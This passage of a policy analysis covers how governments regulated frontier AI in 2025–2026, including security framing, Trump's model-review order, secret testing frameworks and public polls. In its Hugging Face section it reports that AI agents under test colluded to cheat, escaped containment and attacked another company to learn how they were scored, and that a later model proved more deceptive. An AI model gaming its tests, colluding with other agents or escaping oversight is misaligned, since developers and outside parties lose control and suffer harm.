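Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who helps lead Trump's AI task force, denies that the government is neglecting the dangers. He argues that a fixed law would soon be obsolete. In an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), he said the worst thing the government could do would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that had unintended consequences.

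He has a point, because fixed compute thresholds become outdated. But legislators can let an agency update the details, as the EU did with its threshold, and a duty to report a stolen model still applies as models improve.

Kupor and other officials also believe that audits and reports to directors would carry legal weight without a new law. A company that falsely told investors that independent auditors had approved its controls could face lawsuits and penalties under securities law, which gives companies a reason to be honest. But securities law protects investors from being misled, and a company can comply by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its planned share sale warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a disclosure that may protect the company in court but does nothing for people who don't own its shares.

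The administration is divided about how much oversight it wants. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worry that regulation would slow developers down or reduce competition between them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Kupor said everyone agreed that "we need to win".

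Trump's advisers do accept some binding rules. The White House (2026) recommended that Congress pass a law under which AI services that children are likely to use must reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Voters already recognise these harms, as they do the harms addressed by the labelling rules in South Korea and India.

### What is left for the next Congress

On the day Trump signed the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required government review of frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all let the Commerce Department review their top models under the voluntary system, so a requirement might have changed little for them at first. It would have mattered most for a developer that refused review, or one that stopped cooperating when a review threatened to delay an important release.

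By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a limit on frontier models nor a general ban on state AI laws. Any unfinished bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump's task force had 120 days from the autumn, so its advice should arrive around then. Kupor has suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among several agencies. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will one day become law.

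Developers want a single national standard, and supporters of regulation want duties that companies can't drop when they become inconvenient. Congress could satisfy both by making the two states' duties national and then overriding their laws. Developers would have one set of rules, and the public would lose almost nothing. If Congress instead overrode those laws and put only the accord in their place, developers would no longer have a legal duty to publish a safety framework or report a serious incident, and the country would again rely on promises. The draft Great American AI Act uses the same compute threshold as the states' laws, but that is very weak evidence of how strict it would be.

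## Does treating AI as a security matter narrow or widen the risks that count?

On 2 June 2026, almost four months before the White House accord, President Trump told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of powerful AI models before their release. He had opposed this kind of oversight for more than a year, but he accepted it as a matter of national security. Britain had made a similar change in language in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). A security framing can affect which risks a government lists, how strictly it treats each one and how much the public can see. These effects can occur separately, as they did in the United States.

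### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization, the best-known theory of how an issue becomes a security matter. They studied what leaders achieve by calling something a security issue, and mostly left aside whether the threat was real. A government may ignore an issue or handle it through ordinary politics, with debates, budgets and laws. An issue becomes securitized when a leader presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and claims that the danger justifies breaking the usual rules. An audience, such as parliament or the public, also has to accept the claim. The government can then take exceptional measures, such as acting in secret or without a vote.

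Buzan and his colleagues usually preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can object and courts can check what officials do. Their theory predicts that governments that treat AI as a security matter will act faster and more forcefully against threats to the state, with less debate. It also predicts that they will pay less attention to harms to individuals. A biased hiring program can ruin someone's career, but nobody can plausibly claim that it threatens the country's survival.

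Some critics, including the political scientist Didier Bigo, think the theory puts too much weight on dramatic speeches. In their view, security agencies mostly extend their reach through routine work. Writing a test for AI models, for example, is routine work for an intelligence agency, but the agency will probably test for the dangers it already knows.

When Faveri and Bhasin counted, only 15 of 74 government AI strategies listed security as a goal. That count understates how much Britain and the United States matter, because they have two of the most experienced government bodies for testing frontier models.

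### Two institutes get new names

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks to be covered. AISI would get a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". When the previous government founded the institute in 2023, it had promised to examine everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

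Kyle told the Commons that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and said in the announcement that AISI's work wouldn't change. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, agreed that it had concentrated on security from the start. If they were right, the earlier promise to work on bias was misleading and the new name was more accurate. But the government also dropped that promise, so critics can no longer hold AISI to it.

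The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but security remained the center's main reason for testing models. The center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for malign foreign influence in other countries' AI. It was also to help resist foreign regulation of American technology, which gives it a second mandate alongside security.

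The table compares what the two governments said each institute would work on.

| Risk | UK, 2023 | UK, from February 2025 | US, 2023–2024 | US, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Included | Named priority | Included | Named priority |
| Biological weapons | Included | Named priority | Included | Named priority |
| Loss of control | Included | Missing from the announcement, but work continued | Included | Not named |
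| Bias | Included | Dropped | Included | Dropped, except for "ideological bias" |
| Misinformation | Included | Missing from the announcement, but some related research continued | Included, through work on labelling AI content | Covered only as foreign influence |
| Jobs | Not a priority | Not a priority | Not a priority | Not a priority |

Risks to jobs were never really on either list, so security framing can't have pushed them off. Both lists narrowed in other ways, but AISI's work narrowed much less than its announcement suggested. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, and in November 2026 it warned Andy Burnham about the danger of losing control of them. Its researchers also helped test how well chatbots could change the political opinions of almost 77,000 British adults, and found that the more persuasive models tended to be less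 accurate.

In the United States, misinformation remained a government concern in a different form. When the center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. Apparently, a harm can still count as a security risk if officials can blame it on a foreign rival, but that is difficult when the harm comes from an American bank's biased lending software.

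The new names probably didn't cause all of these changes. Wired reported in March 2025, three months before Lutnick's announcement, that the American institute had sent its research partners a new agreement without the earlier references to AI safety and fairness. The Trump administration considered much of the work on bias and misinformation to be censorship, so it would probably have ended that work under any name. Britain is a better test of the security framing because its government didn't share that objection, and the framing there removed little besides bias from the risks covered.

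### A review that Trump first refused to sign

The main evidence that treating AI as a security matter widens the risks governments deal with comes from Washington in 2026. In April, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), this alarmed both Silicon Valley and Washington. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to similar agreements it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the move a sharp change from racing to beat China without guardrails.

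Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing new AI models on 21 May, but refused because he feared it would help China catch up. Twelve days later he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The Next Web reported that the draft would also have made the review compulsory, but BGR described only a longer window.

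Under the order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials write a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and cyber defence, decides which models reach that level. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

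The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public may wait longer. The partners' head start is probably the most useful part of the plan. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the grid's operator needs time to fix them before criminals can use the same model. Other parts of the order are meant to help rural hospitals, small banks and local utilities defend themselves.

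The order uses a capability threshold instead of a compute threshold. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for developers, suggests that this could signal a move away from the compute thresholds the federal government used before. Capability thresholds are a better guide to danger, as Koessler and colleagues argued, but the order's threshold measures only hacking. It would not cover a model that could lead a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

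Whether Trump's order widened the list of risks therefore depends on what it is compared with. It is narrower and weaker than Biden's 2023 order, which covered biological weapons and models that could escape human control, as well as cyberattacks, and required developers to report their test results. But it expanded on the policy of the 15 months before Mythos, when the White House had no general plan for reviewing models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of an apparent shift from safety to security, and warns that dangerous models could go unreviewed if developers declined to take part, if officials defined "covered" too narrowly or if the review was too short.

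The government does test for other dangers outside this order. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the American center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The next month the center, now abbreviated CAISSI, asked for comments on draft advice about measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what its users can do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). This work could support a threshold for chemical or biological weapons, but no federal rule contains one yet.

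### Ten days later, the government had a model switched off

The order explicitly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for new models. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, called this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic disabled Fable. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* said officials feared users could get around safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. He said this was the first known time the government had in effect told the leading AI company that its models weren't safe for the public.

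The government stopped access to one of the world's most capable models without a new law or a published threshold, which is much closer to what Buzan and his colleagues meant by an exceptional measure than the order is. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, export-control law fits this action awkwardly, partly because giving someone potential access to a model's future answers may not count as an export. The department could have had a stronger legal basis if it had put model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, on its control list. A Biden-era rule would have done that, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

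The effect spread to other developers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites both dates and argues that the review is voluntary "in name only". No company can be sure what would happen if it refused. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

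Supporters of the review could correctly reply that the order's text contains no such threat. But its licensing clause only prevents officials from using *this order* to require a licence, and doesn't limit what they do under export law. Just Security argued that a compulsory licensing scheme would need authority from Congress and that courts would otherwise stop it. Even so, a developer that wants to release a model next week may find complying easier than suing.

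Treating AI as a security matter therefore made the government far stricter about hacking and weapons than any American frontier AI law. California's SB 53 forbids no releases, while the federal government took a product off the market. The federal approach was also less predictable. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its models, and without a published threshold, a rival couldn't easily tell whether officials were applying a standard or punishing a critic.

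### Thirty secret records

Trump's officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for the review. On 3 August the White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it wouldn't say what was in the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The tests and thresholds were classified, and the framework itself was reportedly unclassified but unpublished. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only the companies taking part would get the details.

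More than two dozen groups on the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Semafor found that people in the industry feared companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result could be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The AI Now Institute, which is usually critical of the industry, complained in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the leaked parts didn't seem to cover many of the main safety concerns.

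On 1 September the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the Trump administration's AI testing framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). The government refused to release this information on 30 October, despite an agreement with the group the month before, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

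Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 records of messages to AI companies about which partners could use a model before its release. The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials seem to have been approving partners for weeks before they finished the rules for approving them. The government argued, among other grounds, that releasing the records could gravely damage national security.

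A government has good reason to keep some of its AI security review secret. Hackers could learn from the tests what to ask a model for, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and so escape the review. But these arguments apply much more to the tests than to the rules about who is covered, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, for example, publishes its limits on the risk from major hazard sites without publishing details that would help someone attack them.

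Secrecy also removes the main way to notice that a government is tolerating more risk. Anyone who compared versions of SB 53 could see that California had weakened the bill. If the NSA's director raised the level of hacking ability at which a model counts as covered, outsiders would see only that fewer models were being held back, and might take this as good news.

The American center became less open at about the same time. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June that the White House had told the center to stop publishing its reviews of models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the center's staff were reporting to the White House and it had no permanent leader (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). It still publishes some advice on how to test models, but a hospital deciding whether to trust a particular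 model needs the results of tests on that model.

Security work doesn't have to be this secretive. AISI still publishes findings about hacking, including how quickly new models beat its hardest tests, and it is now part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The difference between Britain and the United States probably has more to do with who controls the testing and what the Trump White House wants to make public than with calling the work "security".

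### Britain's back door

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may achieve part of what the promised AI bill hasn't. The government introduced the security bill in November 2025, mainly to protect services such as hospitals, energy and water from hackers, but it also has the clause on inspecting and testing AI companies anywhere in the world.

If Parliament agrees, the clause would help to fill one gap the MPs' business committee identified, the lack of a legal right to test models. It is hard to reconcile with Jonathan Reynolds's fear of losing access to those models, because the right to inspect a developer's offices abroad is more intrusive than most of what the committee wanted. Ministers seem more willing to risk annoying developers when the concern is cyberattacks.

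Parliament can pass a law about a company in California, but it can't make American authorities let British inspectors in, so the clause would work best on companies with staff or customers in Britain. Because the clause is part of a cybersecurity law, officials could also most easily justify using it against cyber threats. It might be of little help with a model that was dangerous only because of the information it could provide about biological viruses.

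### One word for safety and security

Chinese officials hardly have to choose between safety and security, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. A single document can use it for a faulty car, a foreign spy and a chatbot that insults the Communist Party. In 2024 a national standards committee on cybersecurity published an AI Safety Governance Framework whose list of risks included cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, discrimination, disruption to employment and loss of human control over AI. The list covered every kind of risk in the comparison of the two institutes.

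The joint concept seems to produce a wide list of risks, with the strictest treatment for the threats that worry the party most. The framework's guidance on biological weapons isn't binding, whereas public chatbots must pass tests on political content. Those tests also cover discrimination, which the British and American institutes dropped.

The EU has used security mainly as a reason to exempt AI from its law. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. An intelligence agency that buys software to recognise faces in a crowd for such purposes doesn't have to meet any of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. But the Act applies if the police later use the same software to look for burglars.

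Legislators had a constitutional reason for the exemption, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. But it covers some of the uses most likely to threaten people's rights, and the governments that benefit from it also largely decide what counts as national security. Treating AI as a security matter narrows the range of risks that count here, whereas in Washington it added one.

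Developers of general-purpose models keep their duties despite the exemption, because those models also have civilian uses. The EU's code of practice lists four risks for developers of the most capable models to assess: biological, chemical and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The American order covers one of these, so the EU's list is longer even though the EU doesn't treat AI mainly as a security matter.

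Governments can also cite security as a reason to adopt AI faster. Three days after his June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that any system they adopt must be reliable and controllable. But a government that tests models it is eager to use still has a reason to be satisfied with the results sooner.

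### Does talk of security crowd out other worries?

People who fear that security framing narrows attention often assume that the public can worry about only so much. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read that AI could be catastrophic became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants were more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

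This suggests that the narrowing happens inside governments. A voter can worry about several dangers at once, while an institute with a fixed budget has to take researchers off one project to put them on another. However, the experiment only measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of hearing about AI only as a weapon might have a stronger effect.

In *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (2021), Snider, Shandler and colleagues tested how simulated television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure affected 1,022 people in Israel. People who saw reports of an attack felt more threatened and supported stricter cybersecurity rules. Those who saw reports of deadly attacks particularly wanted the government to be required to warn citizens about attacks. This suggests that people frightened by a security threat don't necessarily want to leave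 everything to experts, and it is some evidence against the idea that the public expects secrecy in return for protection.

Security language can also put people off. Myers, Nisbet and colleagues (2012) gave Americans articles that presented climate change as a matter of the environment, public health or national security. The security version tended to anger people who already doubted climate change. Reactions may differ for AI because opinions about it are less settled. None of these experiments compared the words "safety" and "security" for the same AI rule, so it is unclear how much the word alone would change support.

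### Rivalry as a reason to test and a reason to hurry

Both governments say that security helps growth. When Kyle renamed AISI, the government argued that a stronger institute would increase public confidence, get more people to use AI and so "unleash" economic growth. The press release announcing the new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, to help grow the economy. Kyle went further in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he offered an end to "a decade of slow growth and stagnant productivity" and added that none of this was possible without dealing with AI's risks.

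Trump's order mentions growth even earlier, in its first paragraph, where he credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as a way to improve cybersecurity and keep the United States the global leader in AI.

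Concern about China can support testing, speed or openness, so it doesn't by itself determine a policy. It is a reason to test American models, because Chinese hackers might steal one or use one to attack American companies. It is also a reason to hurry. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator used it as a reason for openness. He pointed out that CAISI's public work had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and argued that publishing more research would strengthen American AI.

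Trump objected in May that the order could weaken America's lead, and the review window he accepted in June was a third as long as the draft's. Even the longer review would have reduced that lead only slightly, since testing before release mostly delays sales. The shorter window is therefore fairly good evidence that fear of losing a race, together with industry lobbying, led the government to accept less testing.

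The Fable 5 case is evidence in the other direction. The administration had promised not to hold back American AI, but it still forced the country's leading AI company, which investors had recently valued at almost $1 trillion, to switch off its new model. When officials thought a danger was immediate, they put security ahead of growth, at least briefly.

Treating AI as a security matter may appeal to governments that want growth because it favours risks they can control with little disruption to business. A test for hacking affects a handful of developers and delays them by weeks, while rules against bias affect every bank and employer that uses AI. A minister who listed job losses as a danger would be arguing against the government's own growth promise. This explanation fits the risks both governments kept and dropped, although the American government's views on censorship explain part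 of its choices equally well.

The American order doesn't mention loss of control. The theory of securitization would lead one to expect this risk near the top of a security list, because AI that escaped human control could threaten the survival of the state more than any hacker. The government may have left it out because controlling this risk might require developers to slow down their research as well as their releases, which would sacrifice both growth and the lead over China. Another possible reason is that officials had seen Mythos find flaws in real software by the time Trump signed the order, while most of the evidence about loss of control still came from laboratories. The second explanation became weaker after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The voluntary September accord does cover models that hack other systems, but the government hasn't said that it would hold back a model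 because of this danger.

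## Do accidents and public opinion outweigh growth goals?

If growth promises determine how much risk a government tolerates, its limits on AI should stay loose as long as it keeps making those promises. In 2026 governments kept promising growth while the dangers of AI became much easier to see. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Most Americans had already told pollsters they preferred safety rules to fast progress. If governments respond mainly to visible danger or to voters, they should have tightened their limits despite those promises.

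### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. Three researchers from METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, mostly about ways to cheat on the test, and that about 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

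The damage was small. A Hugging Face manager quoted by MLex (2026) said the intruders had read no datasets, models or other user records. But OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it, and in its own report it blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security, according to Otto (2026) in *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

### Many investigations and no federal penalty

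OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. The next day, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to report safety incidents and be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). Representative Jay Obernolte argued that the hack showed the federal testing body needed more resources (Whitford, 2026, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*). On 23 July, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*).

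Congress then did very little. By late September the kill-switch bill lacked enough support, and a bill Obernolte and a Democratic colleague had drafted in April to require safety tests had also stalled. The chairman of the House committee responsible expected no vote on AI legislation until 2027. These details come from a New York Times investigation summarised in Michael Parekh's newsletter.

State officials were more active. In early August the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop this kind of testing until it could show the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Trump won all 15 states in 2024, but his dislike of AI regulation didn't stop their attorneys general from acting. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI that month, and California did so in September.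 By early November Delaware had also opened an investigation, a year after it approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation and asked OpenAI, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). American law did not clearly settle the question. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the main federal hacking law requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack. The White House's secret framework for reviewing new models had no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). By early December no federal agency had announced a penalty.

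Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report the hack to a state. California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories of reportable incident. Three of these require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's legislators had narrowed the duty to report a loss of control when they softened SB 53 in 2025, so concessions to the industry probably deprived the state of information about the kind of event it later had to investigate.

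California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents, using older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory faces, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

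California wants a court order to make OpenAI stop the harm, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would total $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. California used the law available to it, but consumer law is a poor fit because the hack did little harm to consumers.

### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

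No law set the standard that the model failed. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* notes that developers largely decide for themselves what makes a model safe enough to release. OpenAI therefore enforced a stricter limit than any government required, even though it gave up sales.

The decision is some evidence that accidents make companies more careful. OpenAI was facing several investigations, and another escape would have badly hurt its business. But it gave up little, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A company under less scrutiny, or further behind its rivals, might have released the model, and no regulator would have had clear legal power to stop it.

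### What Americans say they would give up

Polls have found that large majorities favor AI safety over speed. The clearest question about this trade-off comes from a 2025 Gallup survey, which Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), a Fox News poll and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) report similar results.

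| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Chose safety | Chose speed or innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Nationally representative, US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Axios | Americans, 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right the first time, or quickly and accept mistakes | 77% | 23% |
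| Fox News | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | Protect the public interest or promote innovation | 80% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, June 2026 | Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |

Fox News drew its sample at random from a national voter file and hired a Democratic and a Republican polling firm, so its result deserves more weight than one from an opt-in panel. The percentages depend on how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute found support for federal oversight ranging from 59% to 78% across eight questions.

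Rivalry with China doesn't seem to weaken public support for stricter AI rules. Most voters in an April 2026 survey wanted them even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. But many people want both rules and a lead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79% also thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others.

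None of the questions in the table included the cost of slowing AI development. If AI raised growth by one percentage point a year, a household earning $80,000 would have about $8,400 more a year after ten years. Some people who now choose "slowly" might change their minds if they would lose a good part of that income. Limiting only frontier models would probably cost them much less, because most of the forecast gains come from using models that already exist.

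The polls also don't show how much people's views on AI affect their votes. Someone can want strict AI rules and still choose a candidate because of rent or immigration. Gallup found 80% support for safety rules in 2025, before the federal government became stricter, so a change in public opinion probably didn't cause the government to act. All four polls in the table were taken before the July hack, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

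### The votes against data centres

Voters got to decide on one part of the AI boom, the construction of data centres. On 3 November 2026, 41 local ballot measures in ten states proposed restricting it, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

A data centre offers a town tax revenue and construction work, but once built it employs far fewer people than a steelworks did. Capital B found opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These problems affect the neighbours, while most of the gains from AI go to people elsewhere. A promise of national growth is evidently a weak argument to residents who expect to live with the problems.

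However, these votes were about data centres, not how dangerous an AI model should be allowed to be. A town that rejects a data centre doesn't make any model safer, because the developer can build elsewhere and train the same model. A voter could oppose a data centre because of its water use and still accept unregulated AI. The measures also came from places where people had already organised against construction, so they aren't a fair sample of the country.

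The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that worries about AI itself may play some part. Given a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no AI rules, 57% of voters preferred the ban, but only 38% did when the alternative included guardrails. Those guardrails included job protections such as retraining as well as safety requirements, so some who changed their answer may have cared mostly about jobs.

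### Danger came before the strictest action

The order of events helps to test the explanations, although it can't prove what caused what.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's reporting duty and orders a plan for American dominance in AI | Growth promise and looser rules |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Stricter rules |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Growth promise and pressure for looser rules |
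| April 2026 | Anthropic limits the release of Mythos Preview | New capability |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump creates a voluntary review of new models | Stricter, but voluntary |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls lead Anthropic to disable Fable 5 | Stricter, for one company |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | Incident |
| 27 July 2026 | The EU's delay to its high-risk rules enters into force | Looser rules |
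| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models | Stricter rules |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Stricter, but voluntary |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Enforcement of older laws |

The strictest federal action came in June, while the administration was still promising to dominate AI, so growth promises don't always keep limits loose. Officials acted against Fable 5 two months after Mythos appeared and nearly a month before the Hugging Face attack began. A new capability seems to have moved them more than an accident did. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge said in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that the hack might not prompt regulation on its own, but that American regulators had now had several "wake-up moments".

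The two European changes are poor evidence of how governments reacted to the hack, because Parliament had voted for both before it happened.

A milder version of the growth explanation fits better. A government that wants growth may respond to danger, but choose measures that take little of developers' time or money. The voluntary review and the accord both look like such measures. But slow legislatures would produce a similar record. Congress took more than a decade to regulate steamboat boilers, so five months without an AI law is weak evidence that hopes of growth are blocking one.

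| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth promises | Rules stay loose while the promises stand, and governments give way after warnings about lost investment | California and New York weakened their bills; the federal review and accord are voluntary | Officials forced Fable 5 off the market |
| Visible danger | Rules tighten soon after an incident or a new capability, mainly for that danger | The June order covers hacking and followed Mythos | Congress passed no binding limit after the July hack |
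| Public opinion | Rules move towards what most voters want, especially before elections | The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws by 99 to 1 in 2025; companies signed the accord five weeks before the midterms | The federal government still has no binding limit, despite large majorities for safety rules since 2025 |

### How to separate the explanations

Comparing similar states would be a better test than a national timeline, because all the states learned of the hack on the same day. Suppose a researcher picks 20 states that expect large AI investments and 20 similar states that don't. Suppose also that before July 2026, legislative committees had approved a frontier safety bill in five states in each group. If a year later the count had risen to seven among the states expecting investment and 12 among the others, hopes of growth would seem to have weakened the response. If it had risen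 to 12 in both groups, the danger would seem to have outweighed those hopes.

It would be hard to find states that are otherwise alike. California, for example, may have passed the first law partly because so many people there understand the technology. A researcher could look at states that attracted data centres because they happened to have spare electricity. Even then, angry neighbours of the data centres might push legislators towards stricter rules, so the study would also need to measure local opinion.

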